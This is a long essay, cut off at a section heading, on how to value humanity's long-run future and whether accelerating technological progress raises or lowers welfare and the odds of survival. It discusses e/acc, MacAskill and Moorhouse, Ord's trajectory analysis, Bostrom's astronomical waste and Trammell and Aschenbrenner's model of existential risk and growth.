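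Effective accelerationists (e/acc) base their argument on physics. They claim that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture more free energy (energy that can do useful work) and turn it into entropy (roughly, energy spread too evenly to do any more work). Life does this well, intelligence helps life do it better, and they regard capitalism as a form of intelligence that does it on the scale of a civilisation. They conclude that the universe favours futures with larger and smarter civilisations, and that people should follow this "will of the universe". Since the argument is about energy and intelligence, e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

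Even if the physics were right, it would show only which futures are likely, not which are good. A reader's comment under the essay illustrates this with a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer on the grounds that the universe wills the nutrients in her body to feed other living things. However much the doctor knows about nutrients, that knowledge doesn't justify letting her die.

The physical measures also give bad results at their extremes. Entropy is highest when matter has dispersed into a thin, even gas in which nothing further can happen. Valuing low entropy instead doesn't help, because a perfect crystal close to absolute zero has almost no entropy and is just as lifeless.

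Complexity fails in a similar way. One standard definition, Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest computer program that prints an object. Patterns in a novel allow a shorter program, but a program that prints a long string of random letters has to contain nearly the whole string. Random noise therefore has the highest complexity for its length, and a page of random letters scores higher than a page of Tolstoy. Energy use fails because it counts waste as value. A town that heats its houses with the windows open scores higher than an equally warm town with good insulation.

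Defenders can fairly answer that nobody wants gas or noise. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* describes civilisations that convert free energy "to utility", which a cloud of gas does not do. In reply to future D, the same text claims that intelligence without consciousness would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, so conscious minds would outcompete unconscious ones. Computer scientists also have better definitions of complexity. Charles Bennett's logical depth, for example, measures how long the shortest program must run to produce an object, and it is low for both crystals and noise.

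These replies mostly leave the problem unsolved. If energy matters because people convert it into utility, utility is the standard and energy is only a means to it. The claim about conscious minds is a prediction, and Beff Jezos and bayeslord offer no experiment or example to support it. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) points out that consciousness might accompany only a tiny share of the useful ways to process information, in which case unconscious machines could do very well. Logical depth doesn't exclude D either, because machines that spend ten thousand years on a pointless calculation can produce something very deep.

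Energy use is a reasonable indicator, because pumps, hospitals and tractors all need energy, and a sudden fall in its use would be good evidence that a civilisation was in trouble. But it is a bad target, because someone who tried to maximise it would choose D.

### The continuation of humanity

Some people would judge a future mainly by whether humans are still in it. According to a report retold in Astral Codex Ten, during a 2015 quarrel Google co-founder Larry Page accused Elon Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life.

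The blog post tests this preference with a hypothetical alien invasion. The aliens are more advanced than we are, presumably conscious, and have hopes of their own, but they plan to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. Almost everybody would want humanity to resist, and the post suggests this is probably not prejudice. It explains the reaction by appealing to people's rights to life, liberty and property, which the aliens' superiority does not cancel. On this account, replacing humanity is wrong largely because of the use of force.

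In *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question session, Moorhouse describes a "humanity forever" view that a great future must preserve recognisably human values. He contrasts it with the view that great futures will differ radically from the present, including in who runs them. Supporters of either view want to prevent an AI catastrophe, but they could disagree sharply about what should come next.

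Continuation is easy to check, needs no theory of welfare, and rules out D. But it is too weak to be a complete standard, because A and B tie when humanity lasts 10,000 years in both. A tyranny that kept people miserable for 10,000 years would also tie with them. It is also unclear how much people could change their bodies and minds over such long periods and still count as human.

### The share of the best attainable future

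MacAskill and Moorhouse measure a future by comparing it with the best that humanity could realistically achieve. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They give that future a value of 1 and extinction a value of 0, and they use gambles to set the values in between. For example, a future is worth 0.5 if having it for certain would be as good as a coin toss between a best feasible future and extinction.

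This standard needs another one to determine which future is best. If we use total welfare, and A is the best attainable future, the four futures score 100%, 80%, 20% and 0%. The ranking is unchanged, but the scores show how far each future falls short of the best.

*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses the shortfall from the best feasible future to argue about priorities. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century and, if it survives, its future will be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Eliminating the risk would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, which raises expected value by 2% of the best feasible value. Raising the value of the surviving future from 10% to 100%, while leaving the chance of survival at 80%, would add 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising it from 10% to 12.5% would add as much as eliminating the risk.

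MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views, but they are uncertain. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that he once put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it might be, and that his views have since changed significantly. He also thinks improving the future if we survive is probably harder than reducing extinction risk, so a 36-fold difference in scale does not mean a 36-fold difference in what a year's work can achieve.

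The low figure rests partly on the idea that value may be a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of other minds. If there are five independent factors and each reaches 80% of its maximum, the future has 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of its maximum value. If each reaches 50%, the future has about 3%. If value were instead a sum or an average of the factors, the results would be 80% and 50%.

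Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate this with a toy model in which each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is worth about 0.03. A future better than three-quarters of the rest is worth 0.034, and one better than 99.9% is worth 0.48. Only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half that much.

In such a model, technology is a poor guide to value. If it raises material abundance from 50% to 100% and the other four factors stay at 50%, the future's value doubles, but only from about 3% to 6%. An assessor who looked only at abundance would put that value at 100%.

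The essay gives examples of problems that abundance would not fix. People might own conscious digital beings as property and treat them much worse than they could. They might fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no friends, knowledge or freedom. Such a future would be wonderful if only experience matters, but close to worthless if those other things matter too. People might also ban the most valuable goods as unnatural, or let whoever arrives first claim whole star systems. In all these cases, the inhabitants could be perfectly content. People in many past societies did not notice what was most wrong with their own society, and the essay regards factory farming as a present-day example.

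### Which moral views are "fussy"

The toy model assumes what it is meant to illustrate, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also examine families of moral views one at a time. They call a view fussy if it implies that people are very unlikely to achieve even half the value of a best feasible future unless they try much harder than they do today to find out what is best and bring it about. On an easygoing view, many of the futures we might reach without that effort would be nearly as good as the best.

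Total welfare is a fussy standard because of scale. The essay estimates that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve roughly one part in 20 billion of the possible welfare. Total welfare is also fussy about how people use those galaxies if a few uses of matter and energy produce far more welfare than the rest. The evidence for such large differences is thin. It includes a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next, but this is weak evidence about minds that do not yet exist because it depends on human memory and human brains.

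A ceiling on the value of the entire universe barely changes this if the universe contains a vast number of other civilisations. Humanity can then move the total only a tiny way along the curve, and the curve is almost straight over so short a stretch, so each additional galaxy is worth nearly as much as the last.

A view that limits value is easygoing only if the limit applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough that one common-sense utopia gets at least halfway to it. Even then, whether the view is easygoing depends on how it handles suffering. Suppose that goods and bads have separate limits of equal size. A civilisation that settled every reachable star system, but devoted one part in 10²² of its resources to suffering, would contain about one solar system's worth of suffering. If one solar system's worth of good gets halfway to the upper limit, that much suffering gets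 halfway to the lower limit and cancels half the value of the future.

The remaining option is to subtract bads from goods first and apply the ceiling to the result. This view is easygoing, but it allows tiny changes to make an enormous difference. A million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of equally intense misery would cancel out, and adding a single utopian solar system would make the future mostly great. Such views can also rank one option above another that gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong.

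### Objections to the narrow target

Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that fussy views have implausible consequences of their own. If common-sense utopia is worth less than half of the best feasible future, we should prefer a 60% chance of that best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guaranteed common-sense utopia. They say their intuitions strongly favour a guaranteed utopia over a 10% chance of the best future, but they think these intuitions are mistaken.

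This disagreement matters a great deal because the essay defines value in terms of gambles. Someone who still refuses the gamble after careful thought therefore has an easygoing standard. The essay can show that such a standard is hard to write down without odd results, but the same is true of every standard discussed so far.

The researcher Carl Shulman raised a different problem in a comment on the summary. If value is a product of very many factors, fixing one of them achieves almost nothing because the others are still wrong. With a hundred factors at 80%, the future is worth about 2 ten-billionths of the maximum, and perfecting one factor raises that only to about 2.5 ten-billionths. Shulman concluded that there is more to gain in worlds that tend to get things right by themselves, through better reasoning and bargaining. In those worlds, he argued, the main task is to prevent disasters,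 such as a permanent dictatorship, from interrupting this process.

MacAskill replied that it depends on the number of factors. With five factors at 80% each, raising one to 100% increases the value from 33% to 41%, which is well worth doing. Moorhouse added that the factors need not be independent. In the toy model, if all five rose and fell together, the average value would rise from about 3% to about 17%, even though the average of each factor stayed the same. Better public reasoning might link the factors in a similar way, since people who are good at noticing one kind of mistake may notice others.

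Another commenter, OscarD, suggested an easygoing view that avoids the problem of tiny changes. It multiplies average welfare by a function of population that grows ever more slowly, so one extra happy solar system hardly matters. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed the basic idea, and that it has other problems. Under this view, we could no longer value separate parts of the universe independently, and early extinction would probably look like a good thing. OscarD agreed that these were important weaknesses.

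A participant in the discussion thread with Moorhouse accepted that the best futures are a narrow target, but asked why we should aim for it if we will probably miss. They compared society to a ship on an uncharted sea and argued that the crew should improve the ship and head for better waters rather than search for one particular island. Replying to another question, Moorhouse warned that a low score can mislead, because a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best could still be far better than anything people have known, and its joys would be real.

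### Acting while unsure

A person who finds several of these standards plausible can still make decisions. It helps to drop energy, entropy and complexity as targets first, since they can be defended only by adding some other standard. The remaining standards will often agree. For example, a cheap malaria vaccine raises total welfare, welfare per life and economic growth, and it does not endanger humanity, so a person can support it without choosing among these standards.

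When the standards do conflict, we can weight each by how likely we think it is to be right. This is attractive because it can favor an outcome that does well by both standards, even if it is best by neither. B has 80% of A's total welfare and 80% of C's welfare per life, whereas A has only 10% of C's welfare per life and C has only 20% of A's total. With equal weights, B scores 80%, C 60% and A 55%.

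This result depends on how we put the two standards on a common scale. Suppose we learn that a fifth future is possible, with a thousand times A's total welfare and lives no better than A's. If that future sets the top of the total-welfare scale, A, B and C all score close to zero there. Their ranking then depends almost entirely on welfare per life, so C overtakes B, even though neither future has changed.

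Moorhouse and MacAskill object to this kind of scaling for the same reason. Around the 1920s, astronomers discovered that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, anyone unsure about total welfare should have responded by giving total welfare less than a billionth of its previous weight in ordinary decisions, which is absurd.

They test several methods on a choice between two options. The cautious option gives a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option gives a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. If every view treats the gap between extinction and the best future as equally large, the cautious option wins easily. If the views are adjusted so that none has higher stakes than the others overall, the cautious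 option wins narrowly. If the views are matched on cases where they seem to agree, such as how bad suffering is, the ambitious option wins. They tentatively think that total welfare and other views with no ceiling on value should get more weight when all the options are better than extinction, but draw no strong conclusions.

An assessor should give the result under each standard separately before combining the results, and should be suspicious of any proposal that comes out ahead under only one way of combining them. If a speed-up looks good by total welfare but bad by welfare per life, decision-makers should know that before they see a combined score.

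MacAskill suggests aiming for a condition he calls viatopia, in which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes without yet knowing what they are. He thinks it would probably have very low existential risk, room for many moral views, many possible futures still open, and careful ways of making major decisions. This answers much of the complaint about the narrow target, because pursuing viatopia means improving society's ability to guide itself. However, stopping to think could delay benefits, and people alive now would bear the loss. Someone confident in Cowen's standard would object to that, but for someone who isn't confident in any standard, it makes sense to accept more delay to avoid choices that later generations could not undo.

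## What a uniform speed-up is worth

Suppose a burst of effort moves all of civilisation a year ahead of schedule, and we judge the result by adding up value over time. The value of that advance then depends heavily on how the future ends, and surprisingly little on most of what happens before then.

### A civilisation that lasts ten years

Suppose a civilisation lasts ten years. Its quality of life is 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and so on up to 10, for a total of 55. A burst of progress at the start puts it a year ahead, so it begins at 2 instead of 1.

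If an asteroid will destroy humanity after the tenth year whatever anyone does, a one-year speed-up still leaves people with ten years, but the values of those years run from 2 to 11 instead of 1 to 10, and the total is 65 instead of 55. The 11 comes from an assumption in Ord's framework that the curve would have continued if nothing had cut it short. People who are a year ahead live to see one year of that continuation.

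Now suppose that the civilisation destroys itself because the next discovery after quality reaches 10 is a weapon that nobody can control. The burst of progress also brings the weapon forward, so people get only nine years, with quality rising from 2 to 10, and the total is 54. Each of those years is better than it would have been, but the total is lower because people skipped the year at 1 and gained no extra year at the end. The Forethought essay compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, so that you reach the best songs sooner but hear one song fewer.

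Delays have the opposite effect. If the civilisation spends an extra year at 1 before it moves on, its total falls to 46 with the asteroid and rises to 56 with the weapon.

Someone who judges by welfare per life could still approve of the advance in the weapon case. The average quality of the years people live through rises from 5.5 to 6, because the year they lose is the worst one. The Forethought essay says the average falls as well, but it averages over the whole period up to the original end, so it counts the empty tenth year as zero.

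### Why the middle of the curve drops out

Nobody knows the shape of humanity's real trajectory, but Ord shows that we don't need to know it to price an advance. Call the size of the advance δ. Let A be the area under the next δ years of the default curve, B the area under the rest of it, and C the area under the δ years that would have followed the end. The default future is worth A + B. An advance with a fixed end skips A and picks up C, so it is worth B + C, and the change is C − A. Both slices are thin, so their areas are roughly their heights times δ:

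Change with a fixed end ≈ (v(τ) − v(0)) × δ

If the end moves forward too, people lose A and never reach C:

Change with a moving end ≈ −v(0) × δ

Here v(0) is the quality of life now and v(τ) is the quality at the end. For the ten-year civilisation, the fixed-end formula gives 9 instead of the exact 10, because quality is still rising steeply when the asteroid hits. The formula is very close when quality rises more slowly.

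Neither formula includes the length of the future. Suppose quality climbs to 10 as before and then stays there until year 100, for a total of 955. If the end date is fixed, a one-year advance replaces a year at quality 1 with a year at quality 10, a gain of 9. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is worth 1% of 955, or 9.55, so the two are about equally good. If quality stays at 10 for a million years, the advance is still worth 9, but the extra percentage point of survival is worth about 100,000.

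According to Ord, if humanity could last a million years, a one-year advance is roughly as important as a one-in-a-million improvement in the odds of surviving near-term dangers. He thinks improving the odds is much easier.

### Other ways to change the curve

A uniform advance shifts the curve to the left, and a faster rate compresses it horizontally. Ord also describes two changes to the curve's height. A gain raises the curve by the same amount at every later moment. Saving a species or a great work of art from permanent destruction might do this. An enhancement raises the curve by the same proportion at every later moment. Better values could have this effect if people adopt them shortly before lock-in, the point at which a society's values or institutions become fixed for a very long time.

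The table gives the value each change adds to the three futures described so far. In the formulas, v̄ is average quality, τ is the length of the future, and γ is 1.01 for a change of 1%.

| Change | Formula | Ten years | A hundred years | A million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year advance, fixed end | (v(τ) − v(0)) × δ | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| One-year advance, moving end | −v(0) × δ | −1 | −1 | −1 |
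| 1% faster rate, fixed end | (v(τ) − v̄) × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 1% faster rate, moving end | −v̄ × (1 − 1/γ) × τ | −0.5 | −9.5 | −99,000 |
| Gain of 0.1 a year | 0.1 × τ | 1 | 10 | 100,000 |
| Enhancement of 1% | (γ − 1) × v̄ × τ | 0.55 | 9.55 | 100,000 |
| One percentage point of survival | 0.01 × v̄ × τ | 0.55 | 9.55 | 100,000 |

With a fixed end, progressing 1% faster is worth no more in a longer future in these examples, because quality stops rising after ten years and there is then nothing left to speed up. If quality keeps rising until the end, the faster society's lead keeps growing and the extra speed is valuable. For instance, if quality rose in a straight line from 0 to 10 over a thousand years, a 1% faster rate with a fixed end would add about 50 to a total of 5,000. With a moving end, a faster rate does much more harm than a single advance if the future is long,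 because people spend less time at every level, including the best one.

True examples of gains and enhancements are hard to find, although both look excellent in the table. If a scientist makes a discovery ten years before somebody else would have made it, she has improved only those ten years, not the whole future. Ord thinks many proposed enhancements don't qualify for this reason. Preventing an existential catastrophe more easily counts as improving the whole future, because such a catastrophe is permanent by definition.

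An advance can be comparable in value to survival if the curve is still rising very steeply at its end. If value grew by 2% a year until the end, being a year ahead would make every later year 2% better, equivalent to a 2% enhancement. Ord doubts that value can grow exponentially for so long. A civilisation that spread through space in all directions at a steady speed would grow with the cube of time, which is far slower in the long run. With cubic growth, a one-year advance adds only about four parts in a million to the value of a million-year future.

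### Whether the end moves

Whether an advance is good or bad therefore depends on what finally ends humanity. The Forethought essay lists the death of the sun, asteroids and supervolcanoes as exogenous ends, whose timing does not depend on when civilisation develops. Nuclear war, using up resources too early, and a slow accumulation of bureaucracy or decadence are endogenous, meaning they come sooner if civilisation develops sooner. The essay does not assess which kind is more likely.

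Economists usually missed the problem because a curve that never ends can be shifted to the left without running out. The essay likens this to a Ponzi scheme in which people each year enjoy benefits taken from the following year, and the debt never comes due.

The expected gain from a one-year advance is p × v(τ) − v(0), where p is the probability that the end is fixed. This is positive whenever p is greater than today's quality divided by final quality. In the example where quality rises from 1 to 10 and stays there, the expected gain is zero if p is 10% and 1 if p is 20%. So a person can believe that humanity will probably destroy itself and still favour an advance, provided that the final years would be much better than the present and the advance does not change p.

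The online essay *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* replies to Ord by arguing that a civilisation that destroys itself probably ended early, governed itself badly and stayed close to Earth. One that lasts until an outside event ends it probably did better in all three respects, so most of the value lies in futures where an outside event fixes the end date. If the two kinds of future are equally likely, we should act as if we were in the more valuable kind, where faster progress helps.

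Part of this argument still holds under Ord's formula. A future that ends early is less valuable, but this does not affect the value of an advance, because the formula does not depend on how long the future lasts. The better governance and wider settlement of long-lasting civilisations do matter, because they would raise the quality of the final years. The essay acknowledges that its bet could fail if, say, self-inflicted endings were fifteen times as likely as fixed ones, while futures with a fixed end were only ten times as valuable. At those odds, the break-even rule requires the final years to be more than sixteen times as good as today for an advance to be worthwhile, however valuable the two kinds of future are overall.

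All this assumes that life today is good on balance. If v(0) is negative, skipping a year is an improvement even if the end also comes sooner. Someone who thinks the suffering of farmed animals currently outweighs everything good in human lives might welcome an advance, as long as progress will eventually end factory farming. If factory farming will end on a fixed date regardless of progress, an advance does not shorten it.

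The value of an advance also depends on whether the lead lasts. Ord calculates that an advance which fades away at some time e is worth about (v(e) − v(0)) × δ. Such an advance does not change when humanity ends, whatever the cause. An optimist who believes that small leads soon disappear can therefore avoid the argument that an advance brings humanity's end forward, but must give up the claim that it improves the distant future.

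### Bostrom's argument about cosmic delay

A fixed-end advance can be worth an enormous amount if the future is enormous at its peak. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, estimated this value in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Stars are burning now with nobody to use their energy, so more of it is lost each year that humanity delays settling space.

Bostrom considers the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that contains our own, which has about 10¹³ stars. He supposes that an advanced civilisation could build computers around each star that perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds at a time. If each lives for about a century, a century of delay prevents 10³⁸ possible lives, or about 10²⁹ for every second. For readers who doubt that a person can be simulated, he gives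 a more cautious estimate based on ten billion biological humans around each star. Each second of delay then prevents over 10¹³ possible lives, roughly a hundred times the number of people ever born.

Bostrom concludes that someone who wants the greatest total welfare should put safety before speed, even though, on these numbers, bringing settlement forward by a single second would do more good than almost any charity. Galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so he reckons that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

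The number of lives lost per second doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies the loss from a delay and the loss from extinction equally. It cancels out, leaving only the two lengths of time. A reader who thinks 10²⁹ is far too high can use a much smaller number and reach the same conclusion, provided that a settled civilisation would last as long as Bostrom expects.

Bostrom also says that even the slightest effect on the odds of eventually settling space outweighs any effect on the date. That is a small exaggeration. By his own reasoning, a ten-year delay loses one part in a hundred million of a billion-year future, so it has to improve the odds by at least that much to be worthwhile. Some delays will not achieve even this tiny improvement. A delay that postpones every danger by ten years and leaves the odds unchanged is a pure loss, and a delay that makes the world more fragile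 is worse.

The reference entry *astronomical waste* notes that later writers who use the phrase from Bostrom's title to argue for longtermism usually mean the loss from never settling space, not the loss from settling it late. Bostrom's paper covers both, but his per-second figures measure the loss from delay.

The conclusion also depends on adding up the welfare of people who may never exist. Bostrom considers a "person-affecting" view, on which our obligations are mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is bad because it would cut short current lives, by perhaps 40 years each for the six billion people alive when he wrote. That would be a terrible disaster, but roughly on the same scale as world poverty or disease.

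Bostrom adds that some people alive today might live to enjoy the settlement of space, if medicine could stop ageing in time. He thinks it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%, and the benefit to those people could be vast. A person-affecting utilitarian therefore has a strong reason to want speed as well as safety, since people who die of old age before then would miss that benefit. Bostrom thinks such a person must balance speed against safety, whereas a total utilitarian should choose safety whenever the two conflict.

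### Growth that is itself speeding up

Supporters of growth can object that a boost to the economy today compounds. If the economy grew at a constant rate throughout the future, and value grew in proportion, making the economy 1% larger now would make it 1% larger at every later date. The whole future would then be 1% better, which is about as good as raising the chance of survival by one percentage point.

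Over the very long run, though, the growth rate has not been constant. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, David Roodman fitted a model to estimates of world output over thousands of years. Output grew faster as the economy got larger, probably because larger and richer populations have more new ideas. This is called super-exponential growth, and the fitted curve, taken literally, reaches infinity within this century.

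The economy cannot grow infinitely large, so if the trend continued, there would be a brief, extraordinary boom until the economy reached physical limits such as the supply of energy or the speed of light. A push today would bring that boom slightly closer. The benefits would be modest for some years and immense for a short time around the boom. They would then almost disappear, because the economy would be at its limits with or without the push.

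Suppose the economy is now growing at 3.3% a year, will reach its limits in 30 years, and will then stay there for a million years. Making it 1% larger today would bring it to those limits about 0.3 years sooner. That would add about three parts in ten million to the value of the future, whereas with endless steady growth the same increase would add 1%.

This result does not require accelerating growth. As in Christiano's argument from saturation, growth only has to reach its limits early in a very long future. Acceleration strengthens the point by bringing the limits closer, which leaves a push less time to compound. But growth may already have stopped accelerating, since the world economy has not grown faster in recent decades than it did in the 1960s. If growth has settled at a steady rate that can last for many centuries, an early push is worth more.

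This argument and Bostrom's both imply that an advance is worth little compared with survival, but that it is a loss only if humanity's end also comes sooner.

### Three replies to Ord

Many economists would object that Ord gives the distant future full weight. They often use a pure time discount, which makes a benefit count for less simply because it comes later. This can reverse his result. In the hundred-year future with a moving end, a one-year advance adds 1 in each of the first nine years and takes away 10 in the last year, for a net loss of 1. With a discount of 2% a year, the early gains are worth about 8.2 and the final loss about 1.4, for a net gain of about 6.8. A discount of just over 0.11% a year is enough to turn the net loss into a gain.

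The problem with this reply is that it gives very little weight to later people. At a discount rate of 2% a year, a person's welfare a century from now counts for about a seventh as much as ours, and in a thousand years for about one four-hundred-millionth as much. The Forethought essay describes the resulting case for progress as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". Cowen cannot use this reply either, because he also holds that well-being matters just as much in the far future.

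Ord accepts other kinds of discounting. A dollar is worth less to people who are already rich, so it makes sense to discount money that will go to richer generations. It also makes sense to discount benefits that humanity may not survive to enjoy. Neither is a reason to care less about the welfare of people who do exist later. He also cites experiments in which people were roughly indifferent to the timing of benefits for others, even if they were impatient about their own.

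Discounting the future more heavily does not always favour growth. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models an economy run by transformative AI in which the risk of extinction rises along with consumption. A higher discount rate gives less weight to future extinction, but also to the benefits of future growth. Discounting therefore supports the case for progress that brings benefits soon, to people now alive and perhaps their children, but it does not show that progress improves the long-run future.

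Another reply, which Ord's argument does not refute, is that the real alternative to progress is stagnation or decline. If the hundred-year civilisation stayed at quality 1 throughout, its total would be 100 instead of 955. Even if progress killed everyone in year 50, the total would be 455, still much better than a century of stagnation. Stagnation at quality 1 would have to last 955 years to match the full hundred years of progress.

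Some people also argue that societies cannot stand still for long, because without growth institutions decay, populations shrink, and the civilisation becomes less able to cope with any disaster. If so, a push that prevents permanent stagnation could be worth far more than an ordinary advance. Each percentage-point reduction in the chance of stagnation is worth about 8.6 in the hundred-year example, and about 90,000 with a million years. But this argument supports more growth only where growth is in danger of stopping, so it gives a country growing at a healthy 5% no reason to aim for 6%.

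The remaining reply is that progress protects us against natural threats. Christiano reckons that a one-year advance removes one year's worth of that danger. The fossil record suggests that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 1,000 a century, or 1 in 100,000 a year. In the million-year future, removing a 1 in 100,000 risk is worth 100, compared with 9 from the advance itself, because it protects the whole of that future.

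The Forethought essay treats this possibility as welcome but points out that it is a new argument, based on a longer future rather than a better one. It also notes that there is little natural risk for progress to remove, while progress seems to be creating larger risks. On the same figures, an advance that raised the risk of self-inflicted extinction by 1 in 100,000 would cancel the benefit of being safe from natural risks a year sooner.

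## Whether a speed-up raises or lowers the odds of survival

A one-year advance is worth little compared with even a small change in the odds of survival, so the case for a speed-up depends mostly on how it affects those odds. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue that the common assumption that slower progress is safer is often mistaken. They find that the growth rate with the lowest existential risk is typically above zero and may easily be high, because dangerous technologies already exist, and standing still would mean living with them indefinitely.

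Whether a speed-up raises or lowers the odds of survival depends on where the danger comes from. State risk builds up for as long as civilisation stays at a given level of technology. For example, countries with nuclear missiles run some risk of war every year, even if nobody invents anything. Transition risk comes from developing something new, such as an experiment that might release a dangerous virus. Faster progress leaves less time for state risk to build up, but it doesn't necessarily reduce transition risk and can increase it.

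### Leaving a dangerous stage sooner

In an earlier draft of the same paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) start with the simplest case, in which the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. Adding up the hazard rate over all future years gives the cumulative risk, X. The chance of never suffering a self-inflicted existential catastrophe is then e^(−X), so a cumulative risk of 0.25, for example, means a 78% chance of survival. They rewrite the sum over years as a sum over levels of technology:

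X = ∫ h(A) / s(A) dA

Here h(A) is the hazard rate at technology level A, and s(A) is how fast technology is advancing at that level. Civilisation passes through each level once, and the faster it passes through a level, the less that level adds to the total hazard.

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.1% a year for the next 50 years, 1% a year for the 50 years after that, and then zero. Cumulative risk is 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55, so the chance of survival is 57.7%. If a burst of progress lets people skip ten of the first 50 years, cumulative risk falls to 0.54 and the chance of survival rises to 58.3%.

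The burst would look like a terrible mistake to people living in year 45, who would face ten times the annual risk they would face without it. It would lower the chance of surviving the first 50 years from 95% to 87%, but people would reach safety ten years earlier. In this example, someone who cares mainly about the next 50 years should want to slow down and a longtermist should want to speed up, which reverses their usual positions.

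If the hazard rate never falls towards zero, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and a single burst of progress cannot change that. Permanently faster progress sometimes can, by making the hazard rate fall more quickly. For example, if the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is time, the cumulative hazard grows without limit, so a catastrophe is still certain. If faster progress makes the rate fall in proportion to 1/t² instead, the cumulative hazard stays finite and survival becomes possible.

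Permanent stagnation makes catastrophe certain eventually, unless the present level of technology is perfectly safe. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the chance of lasting another 5,000 years is less than 1%. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The annual risk may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the dangers of biotechnology again. If the past century were repeated enough times, one of the repeats would presumably end in catastrophe.

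Even if catastrophe is certain, though, it can still be a long way off. A world that stopped at a hazard rate of 0.01% a year would last 10,000 years on average. If it instead went on to develop a technology with a permanent hazard rate of 1% a year, it would last only another 100 years on average from that point. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster progress can shorten civilisation's expected life in this way if lasting safety is unachievable.

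The result also requires the lead to last. If a boost puts technology ahead for a few years and progress then slows until the lead is gone, people spend those years at a more advanced level without reaching any later level sooner. When the hazard rate is rising, such a boost only adds risk.

### Why richer people buy more safety

The simple model gives no reason to expect that advanced technology will ever be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason to expect it is that safety is a luxury. A poor society spends nearly everything on consumption, so risk grows with the economy. As people get richer, they value their lives more and shift resources to safety, until risk starts to fall. Aschenbrenner made the same argument for general readers in *Securing posterity*, published in Works in Progress.

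Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and have used the idea to describe pollution that worsens as a country industrialises and then declines. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that models in which societies increasingly put safety before growth seem consistent with the data.

In the 2024 model, a planner chooses how much of society's possible consumption to give up for safety, for example by paying for pandemic detection or banning a profitable but risky process. The hazard rate is proportional to A^α × x^β, where A is possible consumption, which grows with technology, and x is the share that people consume. A higher α means that new technology adds more danger, and a higher β means that giving up consumption removes more of it.

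The result depends on γ (gamma), which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich. If γ is 1.5, it is worth about 35% as much, and if γ is 2, a quarter as much. When γ is above 1, consumption alone can improve life only up to a limit.

The planner cuts consumption until the benefit of consuming slightly more equals the harm from the extra risk:

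C^(1−γ) = β × h × W

C is actual consumption, h is the hazard rate and W is the value the planner places on the future. When γ is above 1, W approaches a ceiling as people get rich, while the left-hand side keeps shrinking. Rich people lose little by giving up a lot of consumption, but they would lose as much as ever from extinction. With γ at 1.5, quadrupling consumption halves the left-hand side, so the planner has to halve the hazard rate too.

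Long-run survival is possible in this model only if γ is greater than 1. If γ is exactly 1, the hazard rate falls in proportion to 1/t, which is too slow for long-run survival. If γ is below 1, it levels off above zero, because richer people still want more consumption almost as keenly as they want safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies that support values above 1. The result holds at any discount rate, so the planner doesn't need to care much about distant generations.

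The simulation uses values of 1.5 for γ, 1 for α and 2 for β. Technology grows by 2% a year, and the planner discounts future welfare at 2% a year. The simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, so year 75 is roughly the present. The remaining settings are chosen to make the current hazard rate about 0.1% a year, a figure from the economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change.

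The hazard rate keeps rising for about another 25 years, to a little under 0.2%, and then falls. The chance of survival from now on is about 65%. If technology jumped ten years ahead today, people would avoid ten years of danger, and the chance of survival would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

These numbers illustrate the model and are not a forecast, since Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose both the current hazard rate and the approximate date of its peak. Under the same settings, the share of possible consumption that people enjoy falls by at least 1.2% a year after the peak, so a century later they give up about 70% or more of what they could consume. Even so, the hazard rate eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, and more than nine-tenths of the cumulative risk comes after the peak, spread over many centuries.

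Policy also strengthens the case for speed. Expecting faster growth makes the future more valuable to protect, so the planner chooses more safety even before the growth arrives. Trammell and Aschenbrenner calculate that making society permanently richer by some percentage can affect survival about as much as cutting the planner's discount rate by the same percentage. Growth could therefore do some of what longtermists hope to achieve by persuading governments to care more about the future.

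### Danger in the next invention

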